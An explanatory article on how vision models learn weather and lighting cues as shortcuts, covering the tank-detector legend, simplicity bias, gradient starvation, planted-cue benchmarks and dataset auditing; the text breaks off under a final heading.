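# Weather and lighting as shortcut features in vision systems

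## What a weather or lighting shortcut is

A computer-vision model learns to identify what is in an image from examples that people have labeled. If the examples of one thing mostly show sunshine and the examples of another mostly show cloud, the model can score well by telling sunshine from cloud, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Light, season and weather can easily become shortcuts because they change nearly every pixel of an outdoor image. The fault stays hidden until the model processes a sunny image of something that its training images showed only under cloud.

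The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In the version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the rest correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

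Yudkowsky warned that the parable might not be true. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), a thesis on causal inference, cites his version but presents it as history. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, calls it a legend, and in its version the network counts blue pixels in the sky.

### Where the tank story comes from

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern, collects versions of the story from 1992 to 2017, and almost every detail varies. In 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, described tanks photographed in sunshine and empty woods photographed under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. Elsewhere, the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. It may rely on the time of day, the blurriness of spy photographs or the forest behind the tank. The researchers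 may notice the problem within hours, or the system may fail in front of military officers. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version of the tank story that doesn't involve weather. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, he described a perceptron (an early, simple kind of neural network) that perfectly separated forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, the researchers found that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, which left one set of pictures slightly darker. Minsky didn't name an institution, person or date for this experiment. He had found a similar shortcut himself in a friend's perceptron, which distinguished Bach chorales from students' chorales by the notes in one bottom corner of the page.

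Doubts about the story are as old as its printed versions. The Dreyfus article calls it a "legend", and Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats it nearly word for word without that qualification, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Fernando Pereira, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, passed on a version in RISKS Digest (1994), a forum on computer hazards, and asked whether it had really happened.

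The nearest thing to an origin for this idea is an objection that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in an email, which appears in the online post *machine learning and unintended consequences*. About half a century before the email, at a meeting in Los Angeles, a speaker had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture without them from a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He does not mention in the email whether anyone checked this.

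Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1962 and 1963 built a layered network at the company Philco-Ford to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a rebuttal. The design is also evidence against Fredkin's explanation. Before a photograph reached the network, a filter reduced it to something like an edge drawing, which eliminated absolute brightness, according to a 1962 project report. Shadows have edges too, so the filter alone does not rule out every version of the story. But the photographs seem to share similar lighting, and the aircraft seem to have flown too low for clouds to come between camera and ground.

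It is a guess that this was the talk Fredkin heard, and a secret failure would leave about as little public record as no failure. Gwern answers that a real project would have produced declassified reports or spin-off papers by now. Kaufman, who also thought the story was likely invented, had argued partly that nobody could have attempted such a project before the 1980s. He withdrew that argument after a reader pointed out Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper. The contradictions between the versions are harder to explain away, and the story probably never happened as people tell it. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists it as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, marked as potentially apocryphal. The database dates the incident to 20 September 2011, the same date as an online comment that calls the story "probably apocryphal".

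Gwern also doubts that a modern network would fail in exactly this way. Standard preprocessing evens out overall brightness, and developers often add lightened and darkened copies of the training images. Those steps would stop a network from relying on brightness, the cue in Minsky's version, but would do much less to stop it from relying on whether the woods had shadows, the cue in the Dreyfus version.

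### Why the held-out photographs could not reveal the fault

The tank story, whether or not it is true, helps define some terms. The *label* is the answer the model is trained to reproduce for an image, here "tank" or "no tank". A *feature* is any property of the image that the model could compute, such as the outline of a turret or the average brightness. The *capture condition* is the circumstances in which someone took the image, such as the hour, season, weather, sun angle and camera settings. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but may not hold where people use the model. The feature becomes a *shortcut feature* only when the trained model relies on it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between a correlation in the data and a model's use of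 it. Inspecting the data can reveal the correlation, but only tests on the model can show whether the model relies on it.

Developers usually check a model with a *held-out test*, measuring its accuracy on images they set aside at random before training. This detects overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorized its training images and does poorly on new ones, but it doesn't detect a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlation in both the training and test images.

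In the tank example, a rule that answers "tank" whenever the sky is cloudy scores 100 out of 100 on both the training and held-out photographs. If the Pentagon's photographs showed half the tanks and half the empty woods under each kind of sky, the same rule would score 50 percent on them. In general, the rule's accuracy equals *m*, the fraction of images that pair each label with the sky that accompanied it in training. The user cares about *m* in the field, but the held-out test measures it in the collected data, and a larger test set from the same photo sessions would only make that measurement more precise.

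Pereira's version gets this right, since the difference in brightness appears in both the training set and the original test set. In several other versions, the network fails on the first photographs held back from training. Gwern points out that this would be overfitting, which is a different fault.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same problem in a small experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with that layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fitted the original images equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since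 the moons were smaller. More images from the same source could not have distinguished these rules. Doing so requires a test set that differs systematically from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. *Distribution shift* is the general name for any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

### Hidden, unfamiliar, or misleading

A model can do poorly in fog or at night without having learned a shortcut. Fog may hide the tank. This is *degradation*, a loss of information about the object itself, and a person would struggle with the same image too. Or the weather may be new to the model. If every training image came from summer, the model may fail to recognize a tank in plain view on snow, because the features it computes take values that did not occur in training. Neither explanation fits the tank story, in which only the pairing of sky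 and label changed. The Pentagon's tanks were presumably no better hidden than the Army's, and both kinds of sky had appeared in training.

Some notation helps distinguish degradation, unfamiliarity and shortcuts. Let *x* be the image, *y* the label and *c* the capture condition. In degradation, *x* carries less information about *y* under some value of *c*, whatever the model. In unfamiliarity, the frequencies *p*(*c*) have changed, so the model is applied to conditions that were rare or absent in training. A shortcut harms performance when *p*(*y* | *c*) changes, as when cloud no longer predicts tanks.

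Degradation, unfamiliar weather and shortcuts need different fixes. Degradation may need a better sensor, or a decision not to operate in fog. For unfamiliar weather, more images of that weather should help. To fix a shortcut, the developer has to find images of tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud, because more images of cloudy tanks and sunny woods won't help.

The first thing to check when identifying the fault is the direction of the errors. A model that relies on cloud to detect tanks will report them in cloudy woods that have none and miss them in sunny woods that do. Its errors match the label that accompanied each condition in training, so someone who knew only the training set could predict them. Errors from unfamiliar weather have no such built-in direction, and degradation mostly causes misses and low confidence, regardless of how labels and weather were paired in training.

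A shortcut is harder to identify when a weather or lighting condition was associated with an object's absence in training. Suppose a pedestrian detector's nighttime training images contained almost no pedestrians. The model may learn to treat darkness as a sign that nobody is there, and so miss people at night. Darkness can also cause misses by making people hard to see, so counting misses cannot separate the two causes. Testing with a pedestrian who is clearly visible under a street lamp is more informative, because poor visibility would not explain a miss. Even then, the miss could be due to unfamiliarity rather than the shortcut, since the training images included hardly any lit pedestrians on dark streets.

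The other sign of a shortcut is that the model keeps reporting an object after it is gone. In Blay Whitby's 2012 version of the tank story, the network answers "tank" when only a bit of gun shows from behind a sand dune, and still answers "tank" when the dune hides the vehicle completely. The photographer had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the pictures of the empty range after lunch, and the network was going by the angle of the shadows. Fog or strange weather can stop a model from recognizing a tank that is there, but is much less likely to make it keep reporting, just as confidently, a tank that was never in the picture.

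Real networks do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label lush hillsides without animals as grazing sheep. If a model's output stays the same after the object is removed, the model did not need the object, but this test does not show what it used instead. On those hillsides, the likely cue is the pasture rather than the light. To establish that the light is responsible, an experimenter has to change only the light. Such a change to one property of an image is called a *counterfactual edit*.

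Average accuracy can hide this kind of shortcut. If 95 percent of the test images pair sky and label as the training images did, a rule based only on the sky scores 95 percent. Evaluators therefore divide the test set into *slices*, subsets of images that share a describable property, such as showing tanks in sunshine. They can then report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of label and condition, which is zero for the sky-only rule.

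### How conditions become tied to labels

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some exist before anyone collects data. Water birds, for example, spend more time on water. Others come from the sampling, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of water birds. Correlations with weather and lighting can arise either way.

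Weather and lighting shortcuts arise most simply from the order in which photographs are taken. Photographing all of one class and then all of another saves effort, but it means the classes are photographed on different days. Whitby's photographer worked this way, and backgrounds that give away the target in radar images of military vehicles have a similar cause. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich has described a real instance, which Gwern quotes, from a project to photograph 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map (a picture of which pixels most affect the output) showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich recommends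 randomizing the order of collection even without knowing what one is controlling for. That seems right, since nobody would have thought to list bubbles among the capture conditions.

This case is stronger evidence than any version of the tank story because it has a named witness, a known cause and a diagnosis. Outdoors, the weather could easily have been the shortcut instead of the bubbles. In another case, a contest to classify fish from photographs, one entrant's network solved the problem almost at once but then failed on the contest's validation images, because it had used the boat in the picture to identify the kind of fish.

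Some events are seasonal, so their labels are correlated with the season however the photography is scheduled. Farmers burn stubble after the harvest, and in many places floods come with the rainy season. If a developer takes positive examples from the event and negative ones from the whole year, a model can often predict the label from the season. A *crossed design*, in which every label appears under every condition, would remove this correlation, but it isn't possible for events that occur only at certain times of year. The next best option is to take the negative examples from the same weeks as the positive ones.

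Many Earth-observation satellites follow orbits that bring them over a given latitude at nearly the same local solar time on every pass. The height of the sun in their images therefore depends almost entirely on the date and the latitude, so the shadows carry information about both. When one label comes mostly from one region or one season, a model can learn to predict the label from the shadows. Images from other times of day could break this link, but the same satellite has none.

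Keeping only clear images can also create a shortcut if the filter removes a larger share of images from one label than from another. If a developer discards cloudy images equally across labels, no correlation arises, but problems appear later, when the model is first given cloudy images. In the blogger Alexander Harrowell's version of the tank story, the Red Army usually trained in good weather, and the satellite could see its tanks only under a clear sky anyway. The army's habits created a real correlation between tanks and clear skies, and the satellite's limits added one through sampling, because a cloudy picture could never be labelled "tank" even if there were tanks under the cloud.

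### Whether a stable cue is spurious at all

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* reserves the word for features with "no semantic meaning". Statisticians mean a correlation that is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal understanding in only 12. The concern was whether the correlation generalizes to new data in 126 papers, whether it is relevant to the task in 104, whether it does harm in 80, and whether a person would use it in 53. Some papers fit more than one category.

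The choice matters for light and weather because such cues are often both non-causal and dependable. In Bell and Wang's example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not alter the moonlight, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. Gwern has a similar doubt about skin-cancer classifiers that respond to the ruler in a photograph. Dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, and the ruler remains informative as long as they do.

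According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The background is spurious for a model that should classify birds by their bodies, but relevant for one that should classify them by their habitat. The survey also rejects the idea that a spurious correlation must be imperfect. The tank story supports this, since the correlation between sky and label in the Army's photographs had no exceptions.

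An advantage of asking whether the cue will hold up in use is that people can check the answer, but only if the developer says where the system will be used. Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify to which data. A flood detector that relies on storm clouds will do well as long as floods arrive with storms. It will miss a flood caused by a dam bursting in clear weather, and whether that makes the clouds a spurious cue depends on whether anyone needed the detector to find such floods.

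## Why networks learn lighting cues: theory and planted-cue experiments

Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of vehicles in woodland and 500 of empty woodland. The sky is cloudy in 475 of the vehicle photos but only 25 of the empty ones, and the rest are sunny. A model can extract two cues from each photo, the weather and an object cue such as a filter's response to straight metal edges. The object cue gives the right answer for 90 percent of the photos. The cues are independent given the label, so the object cue errs equally often under cloud and in sunshine.

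The best classifier for this data weighs each cue by its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the cue is with one label than with the other. Cloud appears in 95 percent of the vehicle photos and 5 percent of the empty ones, so it adds ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, to the score for "vehicle". Sunshine subtracts the same amount. The object cue adds or subtracts ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20. Since the two labels are equally common, the classifier predicts "vehicle" whenever the total is above zero.

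When the cues agree, the total is 5.14 in one direction or the other. When they conflict, it is only 0.75, but always in the direction of the weather. The best classifier therefore follows the weather cue for every photo, and the object cue affects only its confidence. Counting the photos leads to the same conclusion. The cues conflict in 140 of the 1,000 photos. The weather cue is right in 95 of those, and the object cue in 45.

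| Photos | Number | Best classifier | Object cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, cloudy | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Vehicle, sunny | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Empty, cloudy | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Empty, sunny | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Held-out photos from the same source | | 95% | 90% |
| New photos, weather independent of label | | 50% | 90% |

A developer who keeps whichever model does better on held-out photos will keep the weather detector. If the weather is unrelated to the label when the detector is used, its confidence will also be wrong. The cues will conflict in half the photos, and in those the classifier will assign a 68 percent probability to answers that are right only 10 percent of the time.

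Training worked correctly here. Weather was the better predictor of the labels in the collected photos, and a better learning algorithm would have found the same rule. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports a closely parallel experiment on a dataset called Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75 percent of them. The digits are also red or green, and the color matches the label 90 percent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 percent in another. An ordinary network reached 91.1 percent accuracy on the training images but 23.7 percent on test images where the color matched the label only 10 percent of the time. When trained on gray digits instead, it scored 73.0 percent on the test.

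If the weather were less closely linked to the label, the object cue would be the stronger one. If 440 of the vehicle photos and 60 of the empty ones were cloudy, the weather would predict the label correctly 88 percent of the time. Its log-odds would be ln 7.33, or 1.99, which is less than the object cue's 2.20. The best classifier would then follow the object cue whenever the two cues conflicted, and would score 90 percent in all four groups. But a trained network is not always the best classifier for its data, and it may still follow the weather.

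### Simplicity bias

Networks learn lighting cues partly because training tends to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold separates the two classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

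Brightness is very simple in this sense because the average brightness of a photo is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a single threshold can separate bright photos from dim ones. The average amount of blue is also a weighted sum. A vehicle may be anywhere in the picture, at any angle and in any color, so no weighted sum of pixels will detect it reliably. Other weather cues, such as whether the trees cast shadows, are harder to compute than brightness but may still be easier than detecting the vehicle.

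Shah and colleagues proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their data, a simple coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, while a banded coordinate has one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Both predict the label perfectly, and the rest of the coordinates are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost without error, and its weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the banded one, where *d* is the number of coordinates. The weights on the banded coordinate have barely changed from their random starting values. The proof requires a particular loss function and scale for the starting weights, and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as *d*². It also applies only when both cues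 are perfect, so it does not cover a simple cue that predicts less well than a complex one.

Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple cue that was right 95 percent of the time and many seven-band cues that were each right every time. The networks scored about 95 percent on new data. Shuffling the simple cue among the examples cut their accuracy to 50 percent, so they were relying on it alone. Tuning the training settings did not fix this. When the simple cue was left out of the training data, the same networks learned the banded cues and scored 100 percent.

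They saw the same reliance on one cue in images, this time with two cues that both predicted the label well. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers, even though one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

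Later theory has shown that this applies to a slightly wider range of networks and data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that when one straight boundary can separate the classes, a one-hidden-layer network depends mainly on the direction that separates them, even when many complex features are also available. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the analysis to classes that no straight boundary can separate. In the paper's most extreme case, the network loses every other feature once the simple ones are enough to classify the whole training set. The sky in the tank story would have been a simple feature of this kind, since it matched the label in every photograph.

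### Gradient starvation

A network that has learned to classify photos by their clouds can stop learning about the vehicles in them. Networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is *p* for some photo, the photo changes the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*. Photos that the network already classifies confidently and correctly therefore have almost no further effect, whichever cue it used.

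The woodland photos show how large this effect can be. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for all 1,000 photos, so each pushes the weight on the object cue with a strength of 0.5. Since 900 photos push it up and 100 push it down, the net push is 400. Once the network has learned the weather cue, *p* is 0.95 for the 950 ordinary photos and 0.05 for the 50 exceptions, and the net push falls to 76. Half of that comes from the exceptions. If the weather matched the label perfectly, the push would shrink toward zero as *p* approached 1. A model given the object cue as an input would still reach the best weighting eventually, but a network must first learn to extract the cue from pixels, which may take very long with such a weak push.

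*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined it formally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two are coupled. The proof is for two classes and for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights throughout training. It treats only two features at a time and assumes that the coupling is small.

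In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate them, and the network stopped using the vertical position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not make the network use it again. This suggests that in a dataset where weather almost always predicts the label, removing the last few exceptions could have a disproportionately large effect on what a network learns.

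Their remedy, called spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs so that the network cannot become very confident from one feature alone. It raised the Colored MNIST test score from 23.7 to 68.4 percent. The network still learned the color. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the misleading color, its accuracy was 9.4 percent, the same as the ordinary network's. But it had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the color in most of the test images. By this account, the harm comes from what the network fails to learn, and a model that has learned something about cloud can be safe if it has also learned enough about vehicles. The result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose its settings, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut could not do.

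### Availability

A feature in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues may be strong because it predicts the label well or simply because it is large in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They define *predictivity* as how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* as how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

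Researchers generated data from two hidden features, each of which tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The intended feature had a predictivity of 90 percent, and the shortcut's was 90 percent or less. They varied the shortcut's availability by multiplying it by a constant before mixing both features into a 100-number input. Scaling a feature doesn't change how informative it is, so it doesn't affect how much the best possible classifier relies on it, and the researchers could measure how far each network departed from that classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

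The accompanying theorems show that a very wide two-layer linear network has no availability bias, while in a ReLU network of the same width and depth the bias depends on the product *aμ*. Here *a* is the feature's availability and *μ* measures how far apart the feature's average values are for the two classes. Predictivities of 90 and 88 percent correspond to *μ* = 1.28 and *μ* = 1.175, so a weather cue that is right 88 percent of the time would outrank an object cue that is right 90 percent of the time if it were 9 percent more available. The product gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The derivation also uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network and assumes that each class is tightly clustered. Hermann and colleagues call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Their experiments are consistent with this claim, but their proof covers only one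 simplified network and so cannot establish it.

In images, a cue's availability may depend mainly on its area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label, and trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on these images. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's color was the less reliable cue. They also experimented with Waterbirds, a widely used test set in which water birds and land birds are pasted onto photographs of water or land. The bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color improved accuracy on those birds. Weather and light affect color across nearly the whole image, so they should be highly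 available cues, though Hermann and colleagues did not test them.

### Planted snow, fog and color

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers make a cue correlate with the label in the training data, then test the model on data where the correlation no longer holds. This can show that a network will learn a cue of a given strength, but not how often datasets contain one, because the researchers added it themselves. The planted cues are also strong, usually matching the label at least 95 percent of the time, and many are places rather than kinds of weather.

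In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a linear classifier on the output of an early layer of Inception, a Google image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" if not, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

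The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had counted most toward the answer. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

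Some of that change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. Later work has also raised doubts about explanation tools in general. Before seeing the explanations, more than half of these students did not mention the snow, although two of the ten examples made its role almost obvious. The pattern would be much harder to notice in a real test set with a few exceptions among thousands of images.

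Ribeiro and colleagues also described a shortcut they had not planted. A classifier of online posts about atheism and Christianity scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but 57.3 percent on websites about the same subjects. It achieved the higher score partly by using message headers and authors' names. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such features, scored 88.6 percent on the posts and 69.0 percent on the websites. As with the woodland photos, the worse model scored higher on the held-out test.

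In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues planted cues closer to weather and light. They gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, its own kind of distortion. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) lists the distortions in one version of the dataset, which included snow, frost, fog and altered brightness, but also JPEG compression and pixelation. In training, 99 percent of the images had the distortion assigned to their class. On test images that paired every class equally often with every distortion, the network classified 22.7 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network trained on images without the pairing scored 80.0 percent on the same kind of test.

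Image degradation can't explain the loss, because both networks were tested on equally distorted images. The score combines all ten distortions, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from fog or snow. When the link was weaker, with 95 percent of the training images following the pattern, the loss was smaller but still large, and the score was 45.2 percent.

Nam and colleagues also reversed the task, training a network to name the distortion with the object as the planted cue. Its accuracy was 98.3 percent, compared with 99.6 percent when the object and distortion were not linked. They concluded that a correlated cue is harmful only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. This reasoning is partly circular because they judged which cue was easier partly from the result, whereas Shah and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues defined simplicity and availability before training.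 But the order of learning also supported their conclusion. When the cue was harmful, the network's error on images that followed the pattern quickly fell to almost zero, while its error on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only afterward, which is much the same order that gradient starvation would produce.

*Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) describes an even subtler cue, a slight change of overall color for each class, as if someone had photographed one class in the morning and the other in the evening. The paper proposes deliberately adding such shortcuts to published images to protect them.

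### Planted places: Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles

Newer benchmarks use image generators, which make it easy to produce every combination of object and surroundings. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds, with the place as the planted cue (desert, jungle, dirt, mountain, snow or beach). The prompts also varied the light and weather, with phrases such as "foggy day" and "pale sunrise", but only to make the pictures more diverse.

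In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97 percent of the images in one part of the training data and 87 percent in another, and the remaining images share a single background. At test time, each breed appears against a background it never had in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds during training and the other two breeds share two more, so the background indicates which pair a dog belongs to but not its breed. A network has to learn something about the dogs to tell the breeds in a pair apart, but it can still use the background to choose between pairs. At test time, the pairs swap backgrounds.

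Networks trained by Lynch and colleagues scored 98 to 99 percent on new images with the training backgrounds. When the backgrounds changed, a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 71 to 77 percent on the one-to-one tests and 53 to 84 percent on the many-to-many tests. None of six training methods reached 70 percent on the hardest test. The errors were consistent with a background shortcut. For example, bulldogs in front of mountains were misclassified as dachshunds, the breed that had mountains behind it in training. However, the low scores are not typical of backgrounds in general, because Lynch and colleagues tried many pairings of breed and background and set the difficulty levels by how badly an ordinary network did.

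In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) applied the many-to-many design to vehicles. Their Spurious Vehicles benchmark has 4,096 generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, with 256 images of each combination. Each vehicle type appears in only two settings in training and in the other two at test time. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 37.9 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 9.5 percent. Methods that reweight or balance the groups did no better on the worst group, probably because the training set contained no exceptions to these pairings for them to emphasize.

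Their own method creates the missing exceptions by pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds. First, a small detector finds the vehicle in each image. It is trained on 400 images in which the squares containing the vehicle are marked on a 16-by-16 grid. Another network fills the hole that the vehicle leaves in the background. The program then resizes, shifts or rotates the vehicle and pastes it onto a background chosen at random from any class. A classifier trained on these composites can no longer predict the label from the setting. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.2 percent, or 90.1 percent when exact outlines replaced the detector's.

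The table gives worst-group accuracy from Roder and Schweighofer's experiments. "Hard" refers to the most difficult version of each Spawrious design.

| Model | Waterbirds, 5% exceptions | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spawrious one-to-one, hard | Spawrious many-to-many, hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 71.7% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50, background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
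| CLIP, no training on the dataset | 31.5% | 31.5% | 79.6% | 79.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 73.8% | not reported |

Waterbirds provides a check on the woodland example because bird and background also match in 95 percent of its training images (4,555 of 4,795). Yet the ordinary network scored 74.9 percent on its worst group, not zero, likely because it had already learned from a large photo collection and could recognize birds much more reliably than the example's hypothetical object cue identifies vehicles. Removing the 240 exceptions reduced the score to 33.4 percent, so a small number of exceptions made a large difference, as gradient starvation would predict.

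Background swapping would work less well against lighting shortcuts than against location shortcuts. A vehicle photographed in sunshine has highlights and hard shadows on its body, which remain when the program pastes it onto a cloudy road. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method does not deal with misleading features that are part of the object. They also tested a more generic remedy, blending training images together and randomly changing their colors, but it reduced worst-group accuracy on Spurious Vehicles from 9.5 to 2.1 percent. The planted cue in that test was not color, so the result is weak evidence about lighting shortcuts, but it shows that varying the colors of training images does not protect against every shortcut.

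### How newer models do

CLIP, which learned to match images to captions, and Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that answers questions about images, both beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on the hard Spawrious tests. Neither model trained on Spawrious, so neither encountered its link between breed and place, and their scores don't show that they resist planted cues. For them, the test measures whether the much larger collections they did train on contained a similar link. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that those collections had plenty of dogs and no strong connection between breeds and landscapes. Water birds, however, usually are on water, and CLIP did worse than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, though the unusual category name "landbird" may have been part of the reason. Qwen3-VL did much better on Waterbirds, but its score dropped significantly when the researchers left out the instruction to ignore the background,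 and users can only give such an instruction about a cue they already suspect.

Training methods have improved. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) also exceeded 90 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with no training images that broke the link between bird and background. Models such as CLIP represent a scene roughly as the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas used this structure and synthetic images to learn representations that leave out the background. They found that the unmodified image encoders of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 were still vulnerable to misleading backgrounds.

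Larger models are not reliably better. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, none of them trained on the test datasets. In one test, UrbanCars, a model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong answer. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet scores within about two points of one another had worst-group accuracies of 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 percent.

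In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on UrbanCars 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average drop of 4.2 points. The amount of training data predicted scores better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did the way the data was selected. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered collection of similar size, although the two groups of models also differed in other ways. These results are consistent with the woodland example, where a larger model trained on the same 1,000 photographs would still get its best held-out score by relying on the weather.

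## Auditing a dataset for labels that follow the conditions

Before training a model, a developer can check the dataset for correlations that make shortcuts possible. This requires only the labels and some record of the capture conditions, such as each photo's time stamp or a weather report for that day. The simplest audit is cross-tabulation, counting how often each label occurs under each condition. The mutual information between label and condition condenses this table into one number, as does the accuracy of a *condition-only baseline*, a classifier that receives the condition or the background but never the object.

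### How to read the counts

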